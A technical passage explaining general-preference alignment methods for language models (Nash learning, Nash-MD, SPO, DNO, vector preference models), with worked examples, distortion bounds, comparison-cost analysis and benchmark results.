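An example population with κ = 10 shows why. Suppose 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other answers and nothing from A. When A is compared with another answer, the minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses the other answer 52.5% of the time. Every comparison is therefore split 50–50, so the data can't distinguish A from the other answers, even though A's average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other answer.

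Nash learning matches this limit exactly, and RLHF does worse. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D², and at least about κ when κ is large | Grows at least exponentially with κ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |

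The proof for Nash learning is short. Write U for average utility. Because the curve σ flattens out at the ends, the win rate of one policy over another is at most

1/2 + κ · (U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π′)), where ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ.

Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the policy with the highest average utility within the KL limit. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any permitted policy, including π′, so the term in brackets can't be negative. Therefore, U(π′)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. Gölz and colleagues show that the same guarantee holds for the version with a KL penalty, compared with policies no further from the reference model.

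RLHF lacks this protection because its scores depend on which answers appear in the training comparisons. With κ still at 10, suppose that nearly everyone gets a utility of 0.1 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C, while 2 people in 10,000 get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. A's average utility is then 500 times B's. But if C appears 25,000 times as often as A or B in the comparisons, the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. B beats C 0.025% of the time and A beats it 0.022% of the time, so B gets the higher score. If the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit restricts the policy to choosing between A and B, and RLHF moves it towards B. Nash learning moves it towards A, because it compares the two directly and A wins 73% of the time.

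The example has to be this lopsided because the exponential bound requires comparison data that look very different from what the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the data match the model's output, where they know only the lower bound of about κ. Developers who collect comparisons between their own model's answers are closer to that case. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can grow without limit even for a fixed κ.

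Finite data is a problem for Nash learning too, because the error term in its guarantee grows quickly as the rarest answer appears less often in the comparisons. A language model can write far more answers than anyone will ever compare, so a preference model has to generalise to the missing pairs, and the theory doesn't cover how well it does so. The theory is a sound argument for the Nash objective in the worst case, but it doesn't show which method gives better answers on ordinary data.

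### Nash-MD: playing against a mixture

Self-play, in which a policy improves against itself, is a natural way to look for an equilibrium, but it can cycle. If the policy gives A 60% of the time in the 0.7 cycle, C has the highest win rate against it, so training moves towards C. Once the policy mostly gives C, training moves towards B, and then back to A. The average of the policies over training may approach the equilibrium while the current policy keeps circling it.

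Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods) so that the current policy itself settles down. Each round has three steps, with η for the step size:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference model to form an opponent, π̄_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Work out each answer's probability of beating this opponent, P(y ≻ π̄_t).
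3. Set the next policy to π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̄_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̄_t)).

Suppose the policy in the earlier example starts as the reference model, with 60% for A and 20% each for B and C. The opponent is then the reference model too, and A, B and C beat it with probabilities 0.50, 0.42 and 0.58. With η = 5, one round moves the policy to about 58% for A, 13% for B and 29% for C. In later rounds the mixture keeps pulling the opponent back towards the reference model, which damps the circling.

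With a suitably shrinking step size, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, the bound takes about 80,000 rounds to fall to 0.01. Convergence may be much faster in practice, but the theorem also assumes that the developer can compute the win probability of every possible answer in every round.

For a language model, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with sampling. The policy writes an answer y, the mixture writes an answer y′, and a preference model compares them. The algorithm then changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

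P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

If y wins with probability 0.7 and the policy has not yet moved from the reference model, the signal is 0.2, so y becomes more likely. The 1/2 is a baseline, like the group average in GRPO, and needs no value model because a policy's average win rate against itself is always 1/2. A single comparison is noisy, though, because a good answer gets a negative signal whenever its opponent happens to be better.

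The mixture is also hard to sample from. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each whole answer, and rescaling the results would require a sum over every answer the model could write. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls exact sampling from it challenging in practice. The usual shortcut is to mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates the distribution in the theorem. Munos and colleagues also tried Nash-EMA, in which the opponent's weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights.

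### SPO: rewarding an answer for its wins

Swamy and colleagues keep self-play and accept that only the average policy converges. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), uses the win-rate reward, an answer's chance of beating the current policy's own answers:

r_t(x, y) = P(y ≻ π_t | x).

Training then updates the policy to π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η · r_t(x, y)), or approximates this update with PPO or a similar algorithm.

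Solving a two-player game normally means training two models against each other, which takes a lot of memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one model is enough because the game is symmetric. If both players start with the same policy and use the same update rule, they receive the same rewards, so their policies stay identical.

Suppose the current model writes four answers to a prompt. A, B and C form a preference cycle, and all three usually beat D. Each row of the table gives one answer's probability of beating each of the others. The row's average is the answer's reward, and the last column is its advantage under GRPO.

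| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.3 | – | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | 0.7 | 0.567 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.300 | −1.70 |

The rewards always average 0.5, because the two answers' scores in each comparison add up to 1. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.118, gives the advantages. Swamy and colleagues use a preference scale from −1 to 1, which leaves the advantages unchanged. The optimiser receives only these four numbers, as it would with a scalar reward model.

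An answer's average can change during training, however, even if no one's preferences do. Suppose the policy learns to avoid D and favour A, and its next four answers to the same prompt are A twice, B and C. The two copies of A tie. Each copy now has an average of 0.5, B has 0.433 and C has 0.567, so the advantages are 0 for each A, −1.41 for B and 1.41 for C. A was the best answer in the first batch but is only average in the second. A scalar reward model would have given A the same score both times.

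That shift keeps a policy balanced when preferences form a cycle. Bradley-Terry scores A, B and C equally, so it doesn't correct a policy that has drifted towards A. The win-rate reward favours C as soon as A becomes too common, and is equal for all three only when the policy produces them equally often.

The developer has to recompute the averages as the policy changes, but does not need to retrain the preference model each time. As Munos and colleagues argue, the probability that people prefer y to y′ depends only on the prompt and the two answers, not on which model wrote them. In practice, though, a preference model fitted to limited data will be less accurate on kinds of answer it has never seen.

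A scalar reward model can also approximate this behaviour if the developer keeps retraining it on comparisons between the current policy's answers. Its scores then follow each answer's average win rate against those answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that RLHF or DPO, repeated this way with frequent enough updates, may reach the Nash policy on average. If so, whether the reward is updated with the policy matters more than whether training uses scores or comparisons.

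SPO's guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds. The distance between this average and a Nash policy depends on regret, which is how much better the best fixed policy would have done in hindsight. For the exact algorithm, the distance after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. When one policy clearly beats all the others, the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T.

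Swamy and colleagues developed SPO on simulated control tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot, rather than on language models. In those tasks, they could keep a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts and compare each new attempt with all of them. Answers to different prompts can't be compared this way, so a language model must write several answers to each prompt.

### Direct Nash Optimization in theory

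SPO's reward changes while the policy is learning from it, and any value model has to adjust to changes in both. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by working in large batches. Its algorithm, DNO, fixes the policy π_t at the start of each round, computes win-rate rewards against it, and finds the next policy by regression.

Under SPO's exact update, the log of π_{t+1}(y | x)/π_t(y | x) equals η · r_t(x, y) minus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, as it does in DPO. For a pair y₁ and y₂, DNO therefore sets a target and a prediction:

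target: z = σ(r_t(x, y₁) − r_t(x, y₂))

prediction: ẑ = σ((1/η) · [log(π(y₁ | x)/π_t(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π_t(y₂ | x))]).

The loss is −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ), which is smallest when the prediction ẑ equals the target z. In the table, A and D have rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, so the target is σ(0.6 − 0.3), or about 0.574. With η = 10, the prediction equals the target when the ratio of A's probability to D's has grown by a factor of e³, or about 20.

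Unlike PPO, this regression can use answers from any source, so Rosset and colleagues add answers from a stronger model, the teacher.

They also prove that each exact update yields a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time, with a margin that grows with the distance between them. This guarantee doesn't rule out going in circles. In the 0.7 cycle, a policy that always gives C beats one that always gives A, one that always gives B beats the C policy, and the A policy beats the B policy. Training could therefore improve on the previous policy at every step and be back where it began after three changes. None of the three is the Nash policy, which is their average.

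### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

The version that Rosset and colleagues ran differs from the algorithm they analysed at almost every step.

| Step | In theory | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers | Each answer's probability of beating the current policy | GPT-4-Turbo's ratings on a 6-point scale |
| Choosing pairs | Any pair of answers | Pairs with a large gap in ratings |
| Target for the better answer | At most 0.73 | 1, as in DPO |
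| Final policy | The average over all rounds | The best checkpoint on validation data |

In each round, the model writes five answers to every prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo supplies a sixth as the teacher. GPT-4-Turbo then rates all six side by side against a rubric. In each training pair, the preferred answer must score at least 5, and the rejected answer must score at least 2 points lower, or 1 point lower if the preferred answer is the model's own. The developers also add up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before that, so that the model doesn't return to old mistakes. Training uses the DPO loss, with the policy from the start of the round as the reference model.

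Rosset and colleagues regard GPT-4-Turbo as a "best-effort general preference model" because it rates the six candidates for each prompt together. But ratings on one scale always form a ranking, perhaps with ties, so the preference pairs from one prompt can't contain a cycle. Rating the candidates side by side may still make each rating depend on the other answers. The teacher's answers were fixed in advance, yet their average rating fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds as the model being trained improved. Each round used different prompts, however, so harder prompts could also explain the drop.

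The target changes because win rates, which serve as the rewards, lie between 0 and 1. Two rewards can therefore differ by at most 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the target can never approach the 1 that DPO assumes. Rosset and colleagues rescale the rewards to raise the target. Multiplying the rewards by 10 and dividing the step size by 10 leaves the exact update unchanged, but turns a gap of 0.3 into 3 and the target into 0.95. The regression then needs more data to be accurate, so they keep only pairs with a wide gap, for which a smaller multiplier is enough.

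Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical algorithm in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and found this step hard to justify on the evidence. A gap of 2 points on a rating scale need not mean a large gap in win rate, and no one has measured how the two are related. The DPO loss also behaves differently from the loss it replaces. A target of 0.574 gives training a definite stopping point, whereas with a target of 1 the loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes relatively more likely, and only the end of the round or an opposing pair stops that increase.

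Dropping the average policy matters most if preferences are cyclic. To use the average, a developer would have to store the model from every round and pick one at random for each request. Rosset and colleagues call this unrealistic, so they keep the best checkpoint instead. This is sensible if one checkpoint is best, but when preferences are cyclic it can discard the variety that makes the average a Nash policy. Tsai and colleagues didn't evaluate the average either, and they didn't test how the method handles intransitive preferences. They conclude that the practical procedure doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantees.

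Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that their method amounts to a carefully designed iterative DPO, and suggest that such an algorithm could approach the Nash equilibrium of any general preferences. That would require training it on judgments that can represent those preferences. Practical DNO uses a rating per answer, so it is closer to training on a scalar judge than its name implies, and good results from it would not show that giving up a single scale had helped.

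### Representing cycles with vectors

SPO and DNO need a source of preferences, and a judge that takes two answers together has to run once for every pair. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving each answer a vector instead of a score. Their network processes each answer once, and simple arithmetic on the vectors gives the preference for any pair. The number of network runs therefore grows linearly with the number of answers, as it does for a scalar reward model.

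With two-dimensional vectors v = (a, b) and v′ = (a′, b′) for answers y and y′, the log-odds that people prefer y to y′ are

s(y ≻ y′) = ab′ − ba′.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign (the function is skew-symmetric), so the order in which a developer presents them can't affect which one is preferred. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the formula reduces to r − r′, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the vectors have length 1, it gives the sine of the angle from v to v′. With A, B and C evenly spaced around the circle, each then beats the next with log-odds of 0.866, or a probability of 0.704. Three vectors therefore reproduce the 0.7 cycle almost exactly, without any direct comparison of the answers.

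Vectors with more dimensions consist of several such two-dimensional blocks, and the model adds up their contributions. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k dimensions are enough to represent any consistent table of log-odds among k answers. Their network also computes a weight for each block from the prompt, so one block could matter more for a factual question and another for a story. But in practice they fix the length of the vectors at 1 to keep training stable, so Huang and colleagues' result about vectors of fixed length, described earlier, applies. The network also processes each answer separately, so it can't check a claim in one against a contradictory claim in the other, as a pairwise judge could.

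To train a policy, Zhang and colleagues sample K answers and average each one's log-odds against the group:

ŝ(y_i) = (1/K) · Σ_k s(y_i ≻ y_k).

The loss for each answer is then

(log(π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)) − ŝ(y)/β)².

It is zero when the answer's log-probability has risen by ŝ(y)/β. The exact version includes a normalising term for each prompt, which they set to zero, arguing that it nearly vanishes close to equilibrium. As with SPO, the theoretical guarantee applies to the average of the policies, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

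Averaging log-odds can rank answers differently from averaging win rates. Suppose one answer beats one rival 99% of the time and each of two others 40% of the time, while another answer beats all three rivals 70% of the time each. The second answer has the higher average win rate, 70% against 60%, but the first has the higher average log-odds, 1.26 against 0.85, because log-odds rise steeply as a win rate nears 100%. The method therefore solves a slightly different game, in which near-certain wins earn a player extra.

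### Changing the players or the order of play

Later work has mostly kept the game but changed its rules. In multiplayer versions from 2025, a policy competes against several opponents at once, such as its own earlier checkpoints or models with different training. The reward depends on how the policy does against the whole group, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one opponent's weaknesses.

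In Stackelberg versions, the players move in turn. SRPO, which Cohere used for Command A, has this structure, with the policy as the leader and the improver as the follower. The follower's task is easier than finding a Nash policy because it only has to beat the leader's answer. In the 0.7 cycle, it can reply to A with C, to C with B and to B with A, and win 70% of the time without randomizing.

A developer can also use the follower at inference time, when the model is answering users, to revise a draft repeatedly, spending more computation on requests that warrant it. If one answer beats all the others, a good follower will reach it and stay there. If the best answers form a cycle, each revision will beat the one before it without ever settling, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

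## How much pairwise comparison costs

General-preference methods reward an answer for beating other answers, so they require comparisons between answers. They don't require a developer to compare every answer with every other, so the common objection that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers applies only when a developer chooses to do that.

### Counting comparisons

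Each of n answers to a prompt can be paired with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

When training *Nemotron 3 Nano* on human preferences, NVIDIA sampled 16 answers to each of 128 prompts at every step. Comparing all pairs would have taken 120 calls to the judge per prompt, or 15,360 per step. NVIDIA considered this too much computation, so the judge compared each answer only with the next one, and the last with the first. This took 16 calls per prompt, or 2,048 per step.

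A scalar reward model would also have needed 16 forward passes per prompt (a forward pass is one run of the network over a text), and a generative judge that reads one answer at a time would have written 16 judgments. The circle requires no more calls than either.

Even when every pair within a group is compared, the number of comparisons grows quadratically only with group size. N answers in groups of n require N(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the number of prompts at a fixed group size only doubles the number of comparisons. If NVIDIA had split its 2,048 answers into 256 groups of 8, all pairs would have taken 7,168 comparisons, less than half as many as with groups of 16. Groups of 16 require 7.5 comparisons per answer, however many prompts the training uses.

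### Calls and tokens

Calls also differ in length. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts calls and tokens separately. Both grow in proportion to n, the number of answers, for a pointwise judge, and to n² for a pairwise judge that compares all pairs. A listwise judge reads all the answers in one call, whose length grows in proportion to n.

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, each answer has 1,000 and each written judgment has 800. For 16 answers, the totals are:

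| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 16 | 19,200 | 0 |
| Pointwise generative judge | 16 | 19,200 | 12,800 |
| Pairwise judge, circle | 16 | 35,200 | 12,800 |
| Pairwise judge, all pairs | 120 | 264,000 | 96,000 |

A language model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, so writing usually takes longer. The circle writes as much as the pointwise judge and reads 83% more, which adds a modest amount of time. The scalar reward model is much faster than both because it writes nothing. Developers who have switched to generative judges have already given up that speed, whether their judges read one answer or two.

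Pairwise comparison also takes more computation, relative to writing the answers, when the judge is larger than the policy. Nemotron 3 Nano's judge uses 22 billion parameters for each token and the policy uses 3.2 billion, so a token from the judge takes roughly seven times as much computation. If the policy writes 4,000 tokens per answer, including its reasoning, and we count only written tokens, judging by circle would take about 1.4 times as much computation as writing the answers, and judging all pairs about 10 times as much. If the judge were the same size as the policy, the figures would be 0.2 and 1.5.

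### What the circle loses

Besides scoring each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, NVIDIA's judge gives the pair a ranking score s_r, from 1 if the first answer is far better to 6 if the second is. When two answers get the same helpfulness score, NVIDIA uses the ranking to separate them:

s_i ← s_i + (3.5 − s_r)

s_j ← s_j + (s_r − 3.5).

If both answers score 4 and the ranking is 3, slightly in favour of the first, the adjusted scores are 4.5 and 3.5. The tie-break can be surprisingly strong. A ranking of 2 would give 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of 3 points between answers that the judge rated equally helpful.

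An answer's base reward is its average score over two comparisons. The answer appears first in one and second in the other, which partly offsets any bias towards one position. But two scores make a noisier average than the 15 that comparing all pairs would provide. If the errors were independent, averaging 15 scores would make the error about 2.7 times smaller. The extra comparisons wouldn't help with an answer that the judge overrates every time.

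An answer's ranking can also depend on its neighbours. If NVIDIA had counted wins instead of averaging helpfulness scores, a mediocre answer between two bad ones would have won twice. The second-best of 16 answers would have won only once whenever it sat next to the best, which happens 13% of the time. Helpfulness scores reduce this problem because they are supposed to measure each answer's own quality on a fixed scale.

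### Comparing everything with one answer

Another way to save calls is to pick one sampled answer at random as a pivot and compare every other answer with it. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, comparing each pair in both orders, which takes 2(n − 1) calls for n answers. With 8 answers, that is 14 calls, compared with 56 for all pairs in both orders.

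The experiments tested several schemes on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, with 1,000 chat prompts and 8 answers per prompt. The judge was the same small model, without special training. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for length.

| Judging scheme | Calls per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
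| One answer at a time | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All groups of three | At least 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

On the hard prompts, only the two schemes that required the most comparisons improved on the starting model, and the gap between all pairs and pointwise judging was larger than the margins of error. On creative writing, the margins overlapped. The pivot was only slightly better than pointwise judging on these measures, and did worse on AlpacaEval without the length adjustment (42.8 against 46.2). The extra comparisons therefore helped here, but a judge this small probably makes many errors, which is when averaging helps most.

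A pivot's weakness is that every reward depends on one answer. If the pivot is very poor, nearly every answer beats it and the rewards bunch together near the top. If preferences form a cycle, the choice of pivot also determines how the other answers rank. A fixed reference has the same effect, but a random pivot changes from group to group, so no single answer determines the ranking throughout training.

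*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed reference, an existing answer assumed to be correct. Its judge compares the reference with each sampled answer in both orders, so 16 answers take 32 calls. Each call takes little compute because the judge generates only one token, yes or no. The reward comes from that token's probability.

The reference answer caused a different problem. They trained with PPO, whose value model had to predict the win rate against a reference answer that the policy never sees. When they showed the reference to the value model, it was evaluating a different situation from the one the policy faced. When they hid it, the value model lacked information it needed. So they trained a pointwise reward model to imitate the pairwise judge, and trained the value model on the reward model's scores. GRPO avoids the problem because it has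 no value model.

### Knockout tournaments

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *IRPM* that RRM, a pairwise judge, can use a knockout tournament to reduce the number of comparisons to roughly n log n. Finding only the winner takes even fewer. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so 16 answers need 15 comparisons.

A knockout tournament gives little information about the losers. Half the answers go out in the first round, and the results don't show how they rank against each other. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best of 16 answers misses the final 47% of the time, because it lands in the same half of the draw as the best. Errors also do more damage than they would if results were averaged. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the best answer has only a 66% chance of winning all four of its rounds.

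Cycles cause a problem that a better judge can't fix. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. The draw then decides the winner:

- If A meets B and C meets D, A and C advance, and C wins.
- If A meets C and B meets D, C and B advance, and B wins.
- If B meets C and A meets D, B and A advance, and A wins.

A developer who runs one tournament would see a clear winner and no sign of a cycle.

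### Reading each answer only once

The vector model of Zhang and colleagues computes all 120 pairwise preferences among 16 answers in only 16 network runs, but it processes each answer separately and generates no written reasoning about them.

A listwise judge reads the answers side by side. The one Yu and colleagues trained writes its reasoning, then scores and ranks the whole group in a single call. When they converted its training data from lists to pairs, its accuracy on their own benchmark fell from 81.9% to 73.2%, so judging answers together need not reduce accuracy. But the input can become very long, and Song and colleagues point out that an answer's score may shift when the other answers in the list change. And because the judge outputs a ranking, it can't represent cyclic preferences.

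### Training a pointwise judge on pairs

Song and colleagues' solution, IRPM, uses comparisons only to train the judge. Like a Bradley-Terry reward model, the judge learns from pairs and then scores each answer separately, but it writes a critique before giving a score from 0 to 10.

For each training pair, the judge writes several critiques of the preferred answer and several of the rejected one, each with a score. Suppose it scores the preferred answer 8, 8, 7 and 5, and the rejected answer 7, 6, 5 and 4. A critique earns a reward of 1 if it scores the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average of 5.5, or the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average of 7. Otherwise it earns −1. Training discourages the critique that gave the preferred answer a 5 and the one that gave the rejected answer a 7. If annotators marked the preferred answer as much better, the margin increases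 by one point, so the preferred answer must score above 6.5 and the rejected answer below 6.

Training collapsed under a version closer to Bradley-Terry, which rewarded each critique by the average of σ(s − s′) over the score differences. The judge kept widening the gap between the two answers' scores even after it had them in the right order. Rewarding only the order, as in the example above, kept training stable.

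Song and colleagues compared three kinds of judge based on the same 32-billion-parameter model and trained on the same 21,000 pairs.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Pairwise generative judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

IRPM nearly matched the pairwise judge on average, although each was clearly better on one benchmark. On a wider set of four benchmarks, it scored 77.2%, compared with 81.8% for the best pairwise judge, which had different training data. Averaging eight judgments of each answer raised IRPM's score to 81.4%, partly because ties fell from 8.2% to 0.47% of pairs. But judging each of 16 answers eight times takes 128 calls, more than the 120 needed to compare every pair once.

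The researchers also timed each kind of judge, using the same base model and hardware. The pairwise judge here is RM-R1, and the last column covers only the time spent computing rewards.

| Judge | Hours to train the judge | Hours of reinforcement learning | Seconds per step for rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 21 | 38 | 133 |
| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 210 |
| Pairwise (RM-R1) | 60 | 108 | 560 |

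The pairwise judge took about four times as long as Bradley-Terry to compute rewards, and reinforcement learning took nearly three times as long overall. IRPM was slower to train than the pairwise judge but saved 61 hours of reinforcement learning, a net saving of 39 hours. A developer who reused IRPM for several runs would save more.

A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with its rewards improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on subsets of the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, a larger gain than with RRM or an existing Bradley-Terry model. With four judgments per answer, which took as much compute as the pairwise judges, the policy reached 56.6% and also overtook the one trained with RM-R1.

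Song and colleagues say that IRPM needed only a quarter as much judging as RRM, because RRM compared each of 8 answers with four others, for 32 comparisons. But 8 answers form only 28 pairs, so RRM made more comparisons than it would have by comparing every pair once.

IRPM provides the accuracy of a written judgment with less compute than pairwise comparison, but it can't learn general preferences because, like any pointwise judge, it can't represent cyclic preferences.

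### When NVIDIA paid for all pairs

For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, NVIDIA kept the batch of 128 prompts with 16 answers each and used a judge of the same size, but compared all pairs, citing the quality of the training signal. The stage lasted about 30 steps, so it needed roughly 460,000 comparisons, instead of the 61,000 or so that circular comparison would have needed.

This was the expensive case described above, with a judge that uses 22 billion parameters per token and a policy that uses about 3 billion. NVIDIA could evidently afford it, but Yu and colleagues did not test pairwise judges on their benchmark because comparing long lists in pairs was "computationally infeasible". Their benchmark contains 31,806 pairs, about as many as NVIDIA's judge compared in two training steps, so what counts as infeasible depends a great deal on the budget.

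It is less clear what NVIDIA gained from the extra comparisons, because its account of this stage reports no test against the circular scheme. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 83.5 on Arena-Hard v2 and Nemotron 3 Nano scored 67.7. Both started from the same pretrained model, but they also differed in their fine-tuning data and in several other stages of training, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra comparisons.

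### Group averages and self-play

Comparing all pairs makes training similar to the self-play methods, at least if the judge returns win probabilities. This is an inference from the formulas, since NVIDIA doesn't describe its reward this way.

In the earlier example of SPO, each answer's reward was its average probability of beating the rest of its group:

r̂_i = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} P(y_i ≻ y_j | x).

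The other answers are sampled from the current policy, so on average r̂_i equals SPO's win-rate reward, P(y_i ≻ π_t | x). A developer who averages a judge's win probabilities over all pairs and uses the results as rewards in GRPO is therefore running something very close to SPO.

The same reasoning shows that self-play doesn't need to compare every pair of answers. An answer's neighbours in a circle are also samples from the current policy, so averaging over two of them estimates the same quantity with more noise. Making the full quadratic number of comparisons gives a more precise reward but leaves the objective unchanged. If an answer's win probability varies across opponents with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error is about 0.05 with 15 opponents and 0.14 with two. The sampled version of Nash-MD uses a single opponent.

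NVIDIA's judge, however, returns helpfulness scores, and the meaning of an answer's average score depends on how much the opposing answer affects it. If the judge always gave the winner a 4 and the loser a 3, an answer's average would be 3 plus its share of wins, and GRPO would compute the same advantages as it would from the win rate. If the judge gave an answer the same score regardless of the opponent, the average would be a pointwise score, without the correction that self-play applies when an answer in a cycle becomes too common.

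The real judge is probably closer to the pointwise case, because NVIDIA trained it to match a ground-truth helpfulness score for each answer, with larger penalties for larger errors. The tie-break makes it less pointwise, since it makes the scores depend on the ranking when two answers seem equally helpful.

NVIDIA could get closer to a win-rate reward without more judge calls, because its judge already produces a ranking score for every pair. Training on an answer's average ranking score would reward it for how clearly it beats the answers it is compared with. This might not improve the model, but the compute needed for comparisons wouldn't prevent NVIDIA from trying it.

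### How much cost explains

In reinforcement learning, saving time and compute is a good reason to choose a scalar reward model over a judge that writes. It also explains why a developer might compare answers in a circle instead of comparing all pairs. It does much less to explain why the published recipes lack a general-preference objective, because groups usually contain 8 or 16 answers, the number of comparisons in several schedules grows only in proportion to group size, and Zhang and colleagues' model reads each answer just once. Developers also accept slow rewards elsewhere. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on coding problems, running the tests for 2,048 answers took 427 seconds per step on 384 processor cores.

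The cost of pairwise comparison matters more for best-of-n than for training, because the comparisons are repeated on every request while the user waits. The number of answers can also be much larger. A summary of *IRPM* for general readers gives the example of 100 answers, which need nearly 5,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt, which would form about 33.6 million pairs.

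Best-of-n only needs a winner, so a tournament could choose among 8,192 answers with 8,191 comparisons. But these would have to run in 13 rounds, each starting only after the previous one finished, whereas a scalar reward model can score all the answers at the same time. With four answers, the difference is small, since a tournament takes three comparisons in two rounds. With thousands of answers, it would be very hard to justify a written judgment for every comparison or for every answer.

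Even here, the cost argument applies to judges that generate text, not to all general-preference methods. The vector model would process each of the 8,192 answers once, and a modern processor could quickly compute the 33.6 million pairwise preferences from the resulting vectors. The developer would then have to decide what to do if no answer beat all the others. A tournament would still produce a winner in that case, but which answer won would depend on how the answers were paired.

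## Whether general-preference training produces better models

Since cost doesn't rule out general-preference training, a developer's choice should depend mainly on whether it produces better models. Published comparisons usually favour it, sometimes by a wide margin. But most change several things at once, such as how recently the training answers were generated, which model judges them and how long the final answers are. A higher score therefore may not come from dropping the assumption that preferences fit on one scale.

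The usual test is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's answers. Developers report the raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. Judges and reference models differ between studies, so scores are comparable only within a study.

### Early results

In the first experiments, Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising text and Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, so neither involved a general chat assistant.

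Rosset and colleagues tested DNO on AlpacaEval. In their largest run, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo after six rounds. GPT-4 Turbo had also rated the training answers and written the teacher's answers. Tsai and colleagues quote a comparison from the same work in which DNO had a raw win rate of 25.0% after three rounds, compared with 18.2% for DPO on a fixed set of pairs and 8.0% for fine-tuning on good answers.

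That is a clear lead over DPO, but DNO trained on answers from the current policy and a strong teacher, while DPO trained on old pairs. Fresh answers can explain much of such a lead. In other work that Tsai and colleagues cite, sampling from the current policy clearly beat training on a fixed set, even when the developers updated the sampling model only every few steps. DNO's answers also at least doubled in length.

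INPO, a later Nash method that also pulls the policy towards a reference model, reached 42.6% from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using only an open-weight pairwise preference model. SimPO, a variant of DPO that keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, reached 44.7% from another version of Llama 3 8B. The two methods started from different models, so their scores can't be used to rank them, but a high score evidently doesn't require general preferences.

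### DNO reimplemented

In 2026, Tsai and colleagues published an independent reimplementation of DNO, based on experiments from 2024. They split about 64,000 prompts across three rounds and followed the practical procedure described earlier, with GPT-4o as both teacher and rater. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
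|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |

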